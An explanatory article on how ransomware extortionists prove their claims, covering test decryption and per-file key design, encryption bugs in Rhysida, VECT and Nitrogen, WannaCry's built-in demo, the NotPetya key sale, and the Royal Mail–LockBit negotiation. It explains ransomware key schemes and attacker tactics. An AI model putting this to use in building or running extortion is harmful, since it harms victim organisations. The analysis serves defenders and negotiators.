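# How Extortionists Prove What They Can Do: Test Decryption, Leaked Samples and Demonstrations of Control

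## What an extortionist has to prove

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. The victim usually learns of the attack from a note on the affected machines. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026), an analysis of a ransomware program of that name, reproduces a complete note, addressed to "Dear Management". The attackers claim to have encrypted all of the company's files with an unbreakable algorithm, and say that only their tool can restore them. They also claim to have copied databases, backups and personal information, which they threaten to publish if the company does not cooperate. They offer a "sample decryption of up to 4 small files" before payment and promise the tool afterward.

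Whoever has to answer such a note knows little about its authors except that they are criminals. There is not much time to find out more, since negotiations typically last from several days to a week or two, according to Intel 471's *Ransomware negotiations* (2026). The attackers want the company to believe four things:

- that they can restore the files;
- that they hold stolen data;
- that they can cause further harm if the company refuses;
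- that they will keep their word if it pays.

An extortionist can at least partly prove that they can restore files, hold the data or can cause harm by giving a small demonstration. This doesn't prove that they will keep their word, which depends on what they choose to do later. An attacker who successfully decrypts ten files as a test can still take the money and stop responding.

### One key per file

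Attackers usually prove that they can restore files through a test decryption. The victim sends one or a few encrypted files, and the attacker returns them in readable form for free. This at first looks risky for the attacker, because it isn't obvious why the victim can't use the returned files to work out the key.

An early extortion program, the AIDS Trojan, did have this weakness. It scrambled the names of files with a single key, and that key sat in the program's own code, where an analyst could extract it. Adam Young and Moti Yung worked out at Columbia University how an attacker could avoid the mistake, and presented the design at a security conference in 1996 as a warning. They recount it in Communications of the ACM's *Cryptovirology*. The design relies on public-key cryptography, in which keys come in pairs: anybody can lock something with the public key, but only the matching private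 key unlocks it. In the form now common, it works like this:

1. Before the attack, the attacker generates a key pair, puts the public key into the malware and keeps the private key.
2. On the victim's machine, the malware makes up a new random key for each file and encrypts the file with it.
3. The malware locks that file key with the public key, stores the locked copy (often at the end of the file itself) and erases the unlocked one.
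4. To restore a file, the attacker unlocks its file key with the private key, and the file key then decrypts the file.

The two layers of encryption save time. *Ransomware in Windows and Android Platforms* (2020) explains that public-key operations are slow, but in this arrangement they handle only the small file key, however large the file. Some ransomware computes each file key from a combination of keys instead of encrypting a ready-made one, but decryption still depends on one private key that the attacker holds.

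When a victim sends in a file as a test, the attacker unlocks that file's key, decrypts the file and sends it back. Even if the attacker also sent the file key, it would open nothing else, because the malware generated each file key randomly and independently. The test doesn't bring the victim any closer to the private key either. At most, the victim now has one locked key and its contents, and anyone with the public key can make such a pair by locking a number they chose themselves. If such pairs revealed the private key, the scheme would already be broken without any test. The attacker can therefore decrypt as many test files as it likes and give away only those files.

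All this assumes that the criminals programmed the encryption correctly, and they often don't. *A Method for Decrypting Data Infected with Rhysida Ransomware* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) examines a family that locks its file keys with a strong public key, as the design requires. But the malware generated all its random numbers from the time it started running, which had at most 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) possible values. The researchers regenerated the file keys without the private key by trying start times on the files the malware had encrypted first. Rhysida's operators could have passed any test decryption, but a victim who concluded that only they could restore the files would have been wrong, and would have paid for recovery that Korea's internet security agency later offered free.

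An error in ransomware can also stop the attackers themselves from decrypting files. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026), from a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, describes malware for ESXi, the VMware software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. Before encrypting anything, the malware accidentally overwrites four bytes of the public key. Nobody ever generated a private key to match the damaged version, so not even the attackers can decrypt the files. A test decryption is very useful here, because the attackers would fail it.

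VECT is a worse case. It encrypts files of up to 128 kilobytes in one pass, and the attackers can restore these. In a larger file, it encrypts four separate stretches, each with its own nonce, a random number needed along with the key for decryption. It then saves only the last nonce, so the other three stretches can't be recovered. Check Point Research considered this a mistake, but even so, the attackers could restore the "small files" in the offer and not the company's databases and backups.

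The size of the test files therefore matters, and attackers tend to keep them small. Intel 471 reports that groups commonly decrypt two or three small, unimportant files, and it describes a successful test as a checkpoint rather than a reassurance. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, studied 51 negotiation chats from a leaked database of LockBit, for years one of the most active ransomware groups, and found that the free test was a recurring step. A stock message invited victims to attach a few files in an archive of up to 10 megabytes, or to use the group's file-sharing service for anything larger. Victims can ask for more than the standard offer. In *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025), researchers who had let an attacker into a decoy network posed as an employee afraid of losing his job and sent two files for decryption. They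 judged the result insufficient to prove that the attacker could restore everything, and sent more files.

### Stolen data

A company with good backups does not need a decryptor, so attackers adopted double extortion, in which they demand payment both for restoring files and for not publishing stolen copies. They first copy data out of the network (exfiltration), then threaten to publish it on a leak site, where a group names its victims and posts their data. *#StopRansomware* (2026), an FBI and CISA advisory on the Gunra group, describes this model. It is now common. Exfiltration occurred in 76% of the cases from the second quarter of 2026 covered in Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Some groups steal data without encrypting anything.

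Theft is harder for a company to confirm than encryption, because copied files look exactly as they did before, while encrypted files no longer open. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) point out that only some victims have logs that let them work out which files an intruder accessed, and that unusual network traffic does not always confirm the loss of confidential data. An attacker who only encrypted files can therefore claim to have stolen them too and ask for more money.

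Attackers can bluff just as easily when they threaten further harm. They threaten to publish the data, sell it to competitors or alert regulators. TechRadar's *This is a sales tactic* reports that the security company NordStellar analysed 246 leaked conversations between ransomware groups and victims and found that the deadlines were often bluffs.

### Able and willing

Why would a victim pay and get nothing back? Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, give two main reasons: the attacker chooses not to return the data, or tries and cannot. Their model of the bargaining shows what the difference is worth. Let *x* be the value of the files to the victim, *C* the price, and *β* the probability that the decryption key works. A victim who refuses loses *x*. A victim who pays loses *C* for certain and, with probability 1 − *β*, loses *x* as well. Paying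 is the smaller loss only if

*C* < *βx*.

If the files are worth $1 million and the key works half the time, paying more than $500,000 is worse than refusing. This calculation leaves out stolen copies and the fact that payment finances the next attack, which is why authorities discourage it. Ryan and colleagues also assume that the attacker always tries to return the data. If the attacker tries only with probability *w*, the condition becomes *C* < *wβx*. A successful test decryption is evidence about *β* but provides very little evidence about *w*.

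An extortionist may be willing to restore a victim's files but unable to, or able but unwilling. The leaked LockBit chats include two with a Russian organisation and a Russian-speaking victim, whom the group's administrator apparently did not want as targets. He blamed an infiltrator and offered free decryptors. The victims complained that the decryptor did not work, and in one case the administrator said someone had altered the key by hand. If he meant the offer, LockBit was willing to restore the files but could not. Extortionists can also lose the ability partway through a case. Coveware describes a small case from January 2020 in which the attackers stopped replying for several weeks, then wrote that a virus had made their entire team ill. Coveware thought this was a lazy excuse but changed its mind a few months later.

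The standard argument for trusting an extortionist to keep a promise is reputation. A group has a business reason to deliver, because later victims will refuse to pay if it takes the money and returns nothing. This argument has some force for decryption, because victims notice whether their files open, and the specialists who negotiate for them remember. It is much weaker for the deletion of stolen data, because nobody outside the group can see whether the data was deleted. Many advisers overlooked this in LockBit's case. According to Coveware, they recommended payment because they believed the group had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises, and for years nothing seemed to contradict them. Then police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024 and found that the group had kept data it had promised to delete.

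An extortionist who honestly promises to delete stolen data may be unable to keep that promise. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue, affecting many of its clients. Someone reportedly paid for deletion, but a separate criminal group then turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. Extortionists can prove they have a copy by showing part of it, but they have no comparable way to prove that no other copy exists.

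Only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft without encryption paid in the second quarter of 2026. This was a record low, and the firm attributes the decline to growing awareness of what can go wrong after payment. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by contrast, 48% of the victims whose data attackers had encrypted paid. One figure comes from a firm's clients and the other from a survey, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is consistent with victims paying more readily for something they can test first.

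### Signals

Suppose an airline loses your suitcase, and a stranger phones to say that he has it and would like a reward. He tells you it is black and has wheels, which is no reason to believe him, since anyone could guess that. But if he adds that a paperback in the side pocket has your name on the first page, you have a very good reason to believe him, because an honest finder could easily tell you this and a bluffer hardly could. Economists call an action like this a signal, meaning that someone who knows a fact uses it to try to convince someone who does not. A signal is informative when a bluffer would find it much harder to send. It separates truth-tellers from bluffers if only truth-tellers send it, but if bluffers send it too, the signal pools and the listener learns nothing. Even a signal that convinces you the stranger has your suitcase doesn't guarantee that he will return it.

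Test decryption is strong evidence that an extortionist can recover the files, because someone without the private key cannot do it unless the malware has a flaw like Rhysida's. A picture of the victim's folders is weaker evidence of theft. Meurs and colleagues, who analyse such claims as a formal game, note that an intruder can obtain one fairly easily without copying any files.

In *Credibility Signals in Ransomware Negotiation Chats* (2025), Gilbert Hoevel analysed 105 real negotiation chats from five ransomware groups and identified six credibility signals that attackers send, including test decryption and proofs of stolen data. He treats the decision to pay as a principal–agent problem, in which one party depends on another whose conduct it cannot fully observe. He intended the results to help victims' advisers decide which evidence to request as an indication of "attacker capability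 or intent".

The companion study *Trust Me If You Can!* (Hoevel, Brinkmeier and Trang, 2025) examined the darknet sites of ten groups and found that the groups use them to display technical competence and, separately, a willingness to keep promises. The features it lists include tools for proof of decryption and published ethical policies. Only a group with the key can run a working decryption tool, but any group can write an ethical policy, including one that intends to cheat, so the policy doesn't help victims tell which groups will keep their promises.

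*Understanding Transactional Uncertainty In Ransomware* (Hoevel, 2026), a later study of 107 chats, found uncertainty on both sides. Victims worry about repeated extortion, for instance, while attackers do not know how much the data is worth to its owner. An attacker who offers proof may therefore be giving the victim useful information.

This suggests three questions about any proof an extortionist offers: what it shows, what it leaves open, and what the extortionist gives up by providing it. With a test decryption, the attacker gives up very little, only what the victim would have paid for those few files, and keeps the private key. Proving data theft can mean giving up more, because once an attacker has published a document to show that the theft was real, they can no longer threaten to publish it.

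## What decrypted test files showed in WannaCry and NotPetya (2017)

Attackers offered test decryptions well before 2017. CryptoDefense, ransomware that appeared in late February 2014, sent victims to a payment page that demanded 500 dollars or euros within four days and twice as much afterward. Symantec analysed the program that March and described two buttons on the page. "My screen" displayed a picture of the victim's desktop, which the malware had uploaded during the attack, to prove that the attackers had broken into the machine. "Test decrypt" restored one file for free to prove that they could reverse the encryption.

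Both proofs were genuine, but many victims didn't need to pay. The malware generated its keys on the victim's computer, using functions built into Windows, and sent the private key to the attackers' server. Its author had overlooked that Windows kept a copy. Two researchers, one of them Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft, wrote a tool to recover it. According to CIO Australia, Wosar's collaborator offered victims help on a blog but deliberately didn't reveal the mistake. DaniWeb's *How to recover data encrypted by CryptoDefense ransomware* reports that Symantec then published it on 31 March, and that the developer began distributing a version that removed the leftover keys. As with Rhysida, the attackers could pass the test even though others could also restore the files.

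### WannaCry's ten free files

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017 and, according to Quartz, infected nearly 300,000 computers. It copied itself from machine to machine, so nobody had to click on anything. Victims saw a red window with a demand for $300 or $600 in bitcoin and an offer to decrypt a few files for free.

WannaCry's test decryption looked like CryptoDefense's, but the keys worked differently. SecureWorks' *WCry Ransomware Analysis* and McAfee's *Is WannaCry Really Ransomware?* describe an extra layer of keys. The malware generated a new key pair on each machine and locked the file keys with the pair's public key. It also locked the pair's private key with the attackers' public key and saved the locked copy on the disk. When the victim clicked "Check Payment", the program sent the locked private key to the attackers' server. If the attackers unlocked it and sent it back, the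 program would save it in a .dky file and use it to decrypt everything.

Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017), published two days after the outbreak began, identified two decryption routines in the program. The main one needed the .dky file, and the other was only for the free demonstration. While encrypting the machine, the malware picked ten files at random, encrypted their file keys with a different public key and put the files on a list. The private key for these ten was in the program, on the victim's machine.

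WannaCry's demonstration therefore didn't involve the attackers, and it would have worked just as well if they had lost their private key on the first day. A real test decryption would expose Nitrogen's damaged key. But if Nitrogen had a built-in demonstration like WannaCry's, the free files would open anyway, and the victim would learn nothing about whether the attackers could restore the others.

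The demonstration key also opened only those ten files, and nobody had to answer any messages, which may have appealed to people extorting so many victims at once. Victims could not see this from the window on their screen. They saw encrypted files become readable again, as they would have in a real test.

McAfee's researchers ran WannaCry in a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and reading its memory, and copied the victim's private key just before the malware encrypted it. They later put this key where the .dky file belonged and clicked "Decrypt", and all the files came back. The main decryption routine therefore worked, and McAfee concluded that the malware's developers must have tested it at least once. But because the researchers had copied the victim's key before it was encrypted, they never needed the attackers' private key. Their experiment couldn't show whether the attackers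 had that key or would use it for someone who paid.

### Who got their files back

Many ransomware programs give each victim a separate bitcoin address so the attackers can tell who has paid. WannaCry used the same three addresses for every victim. McAfee's researchers intercepted the message that the program sent when they clicked "Check Payment". It contained a random number identifying the infection, the names of the computer and its user, the amount due and the encrypted private key. The attackers could have used this information to return the right key to each machine, but nothing connected the random number to a payment.

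The attackers soon began asking victims to send their bitcoin wallet addresses. This didn't help much, because bitcoin payments are public and anyone could have copied the address of a stranger who had paid.

By 14 May the three addresses had received more than $33,000, but Check Point Research had not heard of any victim getting files back. SecureWorks found no evidence that the attackers were able or willing to decrypt files for those who paid. McAfee's limited testing produced no key even after payment, although a few victims had reported recovering files.

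On 15 May, Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure wrote that his firm had confirmed that some of the 200 or more people who paid had recovered their files. IBTimes UK's *WannaCry* quotes his post but wrongly reports it as saying that 200 systems had been decrypted. A White House (2017) briefing in December attributed the attack to North Korea and said that paying "did not unlock their computers". That was too sweeping, since Quartz had already described a victim who paid and recovered their files.

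The victim, a small land-surveying firm near Seattle, sent $600 on Saturday 13 May. For several days, "Check Payment" showed the payment as not received. One of the firm's owners, Mark Pendergraft, sent six or seven messages insisting that they had paid, but never supplied proof. On Wednesday the program confirmed the payment and began decrypting the files.

Quartz also followed Robert Gren, a man in Kraków who agonised over the $300 and decided not to send it. He wrote to the attackers several times claiming he had paid. On Thursday he got the same message as Pendergraft, "Your payment was received. Start decrypting now."

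The surveyors' recovery is much better evidence than the ten free files. Somebody must have unlocked their private key and returned it, so the attackers had the key they needed. But Gren's case suggests that paying may have had little to do with the recovery. Pendergraft wondered whether the attackers had taken Gren's word, or had decrypted some people's files at random to spread the news that paying worked.

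This changes the calculation for a victim. The rule from Ryan and colleagues' model assumes that someone who refuses to pay loses the files for certain. Suppose instead that a victim who pays recovers them with probability *p*, and a victim who only claims to have paid recovers them with probability *q*. With files worth *x* and a price of *C*, the first expects to lose *C* + (1 − *p*)*x* and the second (1 − *q*)*x*. Paying is the smaller loss only if

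*C* < (*p* − *q*)*x*.

If the attackers cannot tell the two victims apart, *p* equals *q* and no ransom is worth paying, even if they restore most people's files. Two cases are too few to estimate *p* and *q* for WannaCry, but McAfee's analysis gives a reason to think they were close.

Some victims could recover their files without the attackers by using WanaKiwi, a tool that Matt Suiche describes in *WannaCry* and helped other researchers test. It searched the computer's memory for the prime numbers used to generate the victim's private key and rebuilt the .dky file that the attackers were supposed to send. This worked only if nothing had overwritten those numbers.

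When Quartz published its account, the three addresses had received just under 300 payments, worth about $101,000 in total, or roughly one payment for every thousand infected computers.

### NotPetya's key for sale

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry. It spread through malicious updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and reused much of an older ransomware program called Petya. Victims were supposed to pay and then email the attackers, but the email provider quickly suspended the account. A message that Fortune (2017) sent to the address bounced. After that, victims who paid had no obvious way to get a key, even if the attackers meant to provide one.

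While Windows was running, NotPetya encrypted many of the user's files with a randomly generated key. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, the malware encrypted this key with a public key that was the same on every infected machine, and stored the encrypted copy in README.TXT. After a restart, it encrypted the master file table, the disk's index of files and their locations.

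On 4 July someone using the name PetyaA posted an offer on two text-sharing websites, Pastebin and DeepPaste. University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Petya Group Bitcoins on the Move, New Message Posted* reproduces it. The seller asked 100 bitcoin, then worth about $250,000, for a private key "to decrypt any harddisk (except boot disks)". The post gave no payment address, but it included an attached file "signed with the key".

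A digital signature uses a key pair differently from encryption. The signer combines a message with the private key to produce a number, and anyone with the public key can check that the number fits the message. Nobody can produce a number that passes without the private key. The check reveals nothing useful about the private key, so the signer can sign as many messages as they like.

Every copy of NotPetya contained its public key, so researchers could check the signature without the seller's help. SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Decryption Key Sale* reports that Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the security company ESET, concluded that whoever posted the message had the private key.

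A second, weaker piece of evidence came from NotPetya's ransom wallet. Around the time of the posts, somebody sent two small payments from it to the wallets of the two websites. Only someone in control of the ransom wallet could have done this, but the payments link the wallet to the offer only if the same people also wrote the posts, which is a reasonable guess. The same evening, whoever controlled the wallet moved the rest of the money, more than $10,000, out of it.

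David Kennerley of the security company Webroot still doubted that the sellers had created NotPetya. He suggested that they might be close to the creators, or might be another group that had found a weakness in the encryption. The signature counts against the second idea, because a flaw like Rhysida's could let outsiders pass a test decryption but wouldn't give them the private key needed for a signature. The creators could still have given the key to somebody else or had it stolen.

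### The test file

Motherboard, a technology news site, contacted the sellers in their chatroom and accepted their offer to decrypt one file for free. Cherepanov ran NotPetya on a virtual machine, a simulated computer he could safely infect, and gave the journalists a clean copy and an encrypted copy of a Word document about Microsoft software. They sent the encrypted copy to the sellers, who returned a decrypted document about two hours later. It matched the clean copy.

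This was a much better test than WannaCry's. The testers supplied the file, and the sellers had to decrypt it. Cherepanov had kept the original, so Motherboard could check the whole result against it, whereas a victim could often judge only whether a document opened and looked right. The signature had already shown that the sellers had the private key, and the decrypted file showed that they could also use it to restore data.

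Returning the decrypted document revealed very little. Sending the key would have been riskier, because NotPetya didn't generate a new key for each file, so the same key could have opened other files from that machine.

Motherboard pointed out that decrypting one small file did not mean the sellers could restore files in bulk. The document was about 200 kilobytes, and both Cherepanov and Suiche thought that bugs in NotPetya might prevent the sellers from decrypting anything larger than 1 megabyte. Motherboard also sent a file from another researcher, but the sellers had stopped responding. Other journalists also complained that they got no answers.

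Cherepanov's machine was also in better condition than most victims' machines. To decrypt a file, the sellers needed the README.TXT that NotPetya had left on the same computer, because it contained the encrypted key. Motherboard reported in its first article on the offer that it had sent them this file along with an encrypted one. A victim whose disk index was encrypted might not be able to reach README.TXT or the files to be decrypted. The long code that NotPetya displayed on the screen was no substitute. In *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, Suiche (2017) compared it with the code in README.TXT and found that only the one in README.TXT was real.

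### What the key couldn't open

The second stage was the real obstacle. In the original Petya, the code on the victim's screen was the disk key encrypted with the attacker's public key, which the attacker could decrypt after payment. Malwarebytes' *EternalPetya and the lost Salsa20 key* (2017) shows that NotPetya generated the code at random before it created the disk key, then erased the disk key after using it. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* also found that the code was random. It concluded that NotPetya was a wiper, malware that destroys data for good, because the attackers could not restore a disk even for a victim who paid.

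F-Secure disagreed about the label, and its *NotPetya is Full of Bugs and Questions* calls the malware almost fully functional ransomware whose file encryption would be reversible with the author's key. According to Motherboard, F-Secure warned that decryption might fail even with the key if anyone had added, moved or deleted files since the attack, or if the malware had encrypted the machine twice, which it sometimes did.

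The two sides were largely talking about different stages. The test file supported F-Secure on the first stage and had no bearing on the second. The sellers' wording fits this, because they excluded the boot disk, which is the disk a computer starts from and often the only one in an ordinary office computer. Andy Patel of F-Secure thought that most victims probably had corrupted file tables and that the key therefore wasn't worth 100 bitcoin.

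Outsiders later managed to repair much of the damage that the attackers could not. CrowdStrike's *Decrypting NotPetya/Petya* explains how. The disk stage used a cipher called Salsa20, which generates a long run of random-looking bytes, the keystream *k*, and combines it with the data *x* by an operation called XOR. Since XOR undoes itself,

*E*(*x*) = *x* ⊕ *k*, and therefore *E*(*x*) ⊕ *x* = *k*.

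Anyone who knows the data at some point on the disk can work out the keystream there. This doesn't expose other data if the cipher never uses the same keystream twice, but NotPetya reused it constantly because a programming mistake moved the keystream along by only one byte from each disk sector to the next. Most entries in the master file table begin with the same eight bytes, and much of the rest is predictable, so CrowdStrike could recover the keystream from some entries and use it to decrypt others. In its test, it decrypted all but 9 of 27,984 entries.

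CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* extends the method to the files themselves. The extended method recovered 995 of 1,000 test files, and almost all the encrypted files on most of the real disks that the company examined. But it breaks only the second stage's Salsa20 encryption. A document that the first stage had already encrypted would still need the sellers' private key. The sellers had no key for the second stage, so some machines may have needed both their key and CrowdStrike's method.

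### Who was selling, and why

The sellers told Motherboard several people were interested and the price was not negotiable. Their chatroom soon closed. The security researcher known as MalwareTech asked why they would come back, prove they had the key and ask for money if they had never wanted money. Suiche thought they were trolling journalists and wanted to make a destructive attack look like ordinary ransomware again.

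Later evidence favours Suiche's explanation. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included NotPetya. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) says that they acted for Russia's strategic benefit, and puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One victim, a Pennsylvania hospital system, lost its most important computer systems for about a week. The EU had sanctioned the GRU that July, according to CERT-EU. No court has tested the US charges, and they don't establish who wrote in the chatroom. Still, $10,000 in ransoms is very little for an attack of that size, and people who wanted buyers would probably have answered more messages.

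If Suiche was right, the proof was accurate but misleading. The sellers could decrypt the document, which made it easier to believe that they were criminals who wanted to trade. Passing the test was not evidence of that, because someone with no interest in selling could pass it just as easily.

### A signature, a file and a machine

A signature is the easiest of these proofs to check. Anyone with a copy of NotPetya could verify the sellers' signature, while Motherboard's readers had to trust the site's account of the Word document. But a signature shows only that the signer has the key, and it would be valid even if every victim's disk were beyond repair. A decrypted file shows that the key works on real data, at least for a file of that size and in that condition.

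A restored machine shows much more: the attackers have the key, their decryptor works, the data survived, and they chose to help on this occasion. But victims normally see this only after paying. Later victims can learn from it, but they can easily misread it. If Pendergraft had truthfully told other people that his firm paid and recovered everything, they might well have sent $600 without knowing about Gren.

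Janus, the original author of Petya, had no part in NotPetya but gave the most convincing proof when he published his own master key on 5 July 2017, the day after the NotPetya offer appeared. Malwarebytes' *The key to old Petya versions has been published* (2017) reports that a researcher confirmed the key was authentic. It did not work against NotPetya, but victims of the older versions who had kept images of their disks could now hope to recover their data for free.

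## How Royal Mail and LockBit argued over test files (2023)

The people selling NotPetya's key decrypted one small document, which didn't show whether they could restore larger files. In January 2023 Royal Mail, Britain's national postal company, raised the same doubt with LockBit. The two sides spent most of the first two weeks of their negotiation arguing over which files to test.

LockBit works through affiliates, partners who carry out attacks with the group's software and share the ransom with it. One of them attacked Royal Mail on 10 January and disrupted a distribution centre near Heathrow. Computer Weekly's *Royal Mail spent £10m on cyber measures after LockBit attack* reports that almost all mail entering or leaving the UK passes through this site. At the worst point, Royal Mail could not send any letters or parcels abroad.

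We know about the negotiation from a transcript that LockBit itself released on 14 February, after the talks had failed. Computer Weekly's *Royal Mail refused to pay £66m LockBit ransom demand, logs reveal* reports that Royal Mail declined to confirm the transcript was accurate, citing the police investigation. Tim Mitchell of Secureworks told the magazine that LockBit usually publishes a chat once it has given up on payment, to deter future victims. LockBit could have altered or left out messages, but the transcript makes its own negotiator look bad, so it probably didn't invent the whole thing.

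### Two files for medical shipments

The chat began on 12 January. Royal Mail's representative claimed to work in IT, but ThreatDown's *Royal Mail schools LockBit in leaked negotiation* (2023) suggests they were quite possibly a professional negotiator.

LockBit decrypted a few sample files, but Royal Mail's negotiator wasn't satisfied and wrote that "my management have heard that your decryptor might not work on large files". According to ITPro's *LockBit releases entire negotiation history with Royal Mail*, the negotiator then proposed a test on two files totalling 6 gigabytes, and said the files would let Royal Mail keep shipping urgent medical supplies. The negotiator also appealed to precedent, since LockBit had given a children's hospital a free decryptor only a month earlier, according to CPO Magazine's *Royal Mail Ransom Demand Transcript*.

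LockBit seemed willing at first. ITPro and CPO Magazine both read the chat as showing that it then realised Royal Mail might be able to recover with these two files and never pay. Two files could be enough because an entire database, or the whole disk of a virtual server, can be a single file. LockBit refused, accused the company of greed, and offered to decrypt other large files instead.

This was a fair answer to the negotiator's doubt. If Royal Mail only wanted to know whether the decryptor worked on large files, another large file from the same machines would have been almost as good a test, though decrypting it would not have helped Royal Mail ship medical supplies.

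CPO Magazine calls the request a ruse, while ThreatDown leaves open whether the doubt was genuine. The doubt was reasonable either way. Ransomware often handles large files differently from small ones because encrypting them in full takes a long time, and the extra code can introduce mistakes. VECT has such a mistake, and researchers suspected that NotPetya had trouble with files above 1 megabyte.

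### The price and the delay

LockBit demanded $80 million (about £66 million), which it described as 0.5% of the victim's annual revenue, but it had looked up the wrong company. The negotiator explained that LockBit had attacked Royal Mail International, a loss-making subsidiary, and that by the same formula $4 million would be a better starting figure, but LockBit was not persuaded. On 28 January the negotiator wrote that "under no circumstances" would the company pay such an absurd amount, and on 1 February LockBit lowered its demand to $70 million.

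In Royal Mail's last message, on 6 February, the negotiator reported hearing that the board might not want to pay, and added that the files had leaked when LockBit took them and "paying you won't undo that in any way". LockBit sent a few more messages, including "Do you have any offer for me" on 9 February, but got no reply.

By then the company had made a lot of progress without a decryptor. It resumed limited international services on 19 January, when the chat was still mostly about test files, and by 6 February it had restored almost all its international services to some extent. Mark Stockley of Malwarebytes, interviewed in O'Flaherty's *Five Things the Royal Mail Ransom Transcript Leak Taught Us*, considered the large-file request an excellent tactic. "Nothing happens quickly when you're dealing with large files," he said, and each step gave Royal Mail another plausible reason to delay.

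During the delay, the decryptor became less valuable with every service Royal Mail restored, but the stolen data remained as sensitive as before, and LockBit eventually published it. Computer Weekly's *Royal Mail stands firm as LockBit leaks data and renews ransom demand* reports that a 44-gigabyte collection appeared on 23 February, two weeks after the deadline. It included contracts, salary details and disciplinary records. ITPro's *LockBit leaks 44GB of Royal Mail's data* adds that the leak involved personal details of about 200 employees. LockBit was now asking for £33 million, although it was no longer clear what it still had to sell. Royal Mail would not say whether it still needed the decryptor.

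The Grugq, a pseudonymous security writer, praised the negotiator's skill in the newsletter *Learn from LockBit's Leaked Logs* but could not see what the talks were supposed to accomplish. The Grugq argued that Royal Mail was never going to pay, so LockBit was always going to release the data. This is probably right about the leak, and Royal Mail's engineers would presumably have restored services on the same days without the talks. But the company avoided dealing with the leak while its international post was at a standstill, and it had restored the last of its services by 23 February.

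In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations, using records from the police and from a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Victims were less likely to pay when negotiations lasted longer. This doesn't show that stalling works, because a victim who has already decided not to pay has good reason to stall.

After refusing to pay, Royal Mail's parent company spent £10 million on recovery and better security in the six months to 24 September 2023, not counting lost business. That was still far less than the roughly £57 million LockBit was demanding on 1 February, and a company that paid would still have had to do much of the same repair work.

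### Why attackers limit the test

Royal Mail and LockBit were arguing about a problem that affects every test decryption. The most convincing test files are often the ones the victim most needs. If the attacker decrypts them for free, the victim has better evidence that the decryptor works but less reason to buy it.

The model from Ryan and colleagues, in which a victim should pay at most *wβx* for files worth *x*, shows roughly where the limit lies. Suppose the attacker decrypts test files worth *v*, and the success raises *β*, the victim's estimate of the chance that the key works, to *β*′. The victim now has only *x* − *v* left to recover, and should pay at most *wβ*′(*x* − *v*). If the test doesn't change *w*, the chance that the attacker tries, it raises this maximum only if

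*v*/*x* < 1 − *β*/*β*′.

If a successful test raises the victim's confidence from 60% to 90%, the right-hand side is one third. An attacker who gives away more than a third of the total value therefore lowers the maximum the victim should pay. Royal Mail's two files may have held nearly all of the value, in which case no increase in confidence could have made up for decrypting them.

This explains the usual conditions on free tests. PCrisk's *CryptoMix Ransomware* reproduces a ransom note that allows the victim to send up to five files, which must total less than 10 megabytes and contain no valuable information, such as databases, backups or large spreadsheets. In a note quoted by MalwareTips, the attackers offer to decrypt a single file, which "must not be of any value".

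LockBit objected to the value of Royal Mail's test files, not their size, since it was willing to decrypt other large files. In a later stock message, which Castaño and colleagues found in the leaked chats, LockBit told victims how to send files above 10 megabytes. Other groups may use a size limit mainly as a simple way to exclude valuable files, because an attacker often cannot tell what a file is worth to its owner.

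Some attackers will decrypt more files after the first test if the victim asks. In *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence*, the attacker decrypted the extra files that the researchers sent and returned a link to them.

Within these limits, tests take the attacker little effort and can be very persuasive. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reviewed 12 of the leaked LockBit chats and found that victims had used the free test in 11 of them. One victim said they trusted LockBit and didn't need a test, but the agent offered one anyway. Another said after a test that they trusted the group and would pay the same day.

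Meurs and colleagues quote a chat in which Akira, another ransomware group, offered typical terms. It asked for $1 million and invited the victim to upload two or three encrypted files of up to 10 megabytes, which it would decrypt as proof that it could.

In the same chat, Akira's opening message said that it was preparing a list of the data it had taken from the victim's network. After the victim confirmed that they were allowed to negotiate, Akira wrote that it hadn't taken any data. When the victim asked which files it had, Akira replied, "We do not have your files."

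The opening looks like a stock message that Akira sent without checking whether it was true, so a victim who stopped reading there would have worried about a leak that could not happen. Akira's later admission that it had no data is easier to believe, because it removed one of the company's two reasons to pay. An attacker who did hold the data would normally want the victim to know.

### What three files can show

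Suppose a company has a very large number of encrypted files, and 20% of them are beyond repair. It chooses three at random and sends them to the attacker. Each has an 80% chance of coming back intact, so the chance that all three do is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. The company is slightly more likely than not to see a perfect test, although one file in five is gone for good.

If a fraction *f* of the files is unrecoverable, *n* random tests all succeed with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows this probability for three tests, and the number of tests a company would need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

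| Share of files unrecoverable | Chance that three random tests all succeed | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Three tests will usually catch a decryptor that fails half the time, but rarely one that fails only occasionally. Suppose the company starts out thinking it equally likely that all files are recoverable and that 20% are not. After three successes, it should still see about a 34% chance that 20% are unrecoverable.

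These numbers assume that the company picks files at random from everything the attacker encrypted. The usual conditions prevent this by excluding large files and databases, so the results are evidence only about other small files. VECT destroys only files above 128 kilobytes, so a company could send a thousand short documents and get every one back.

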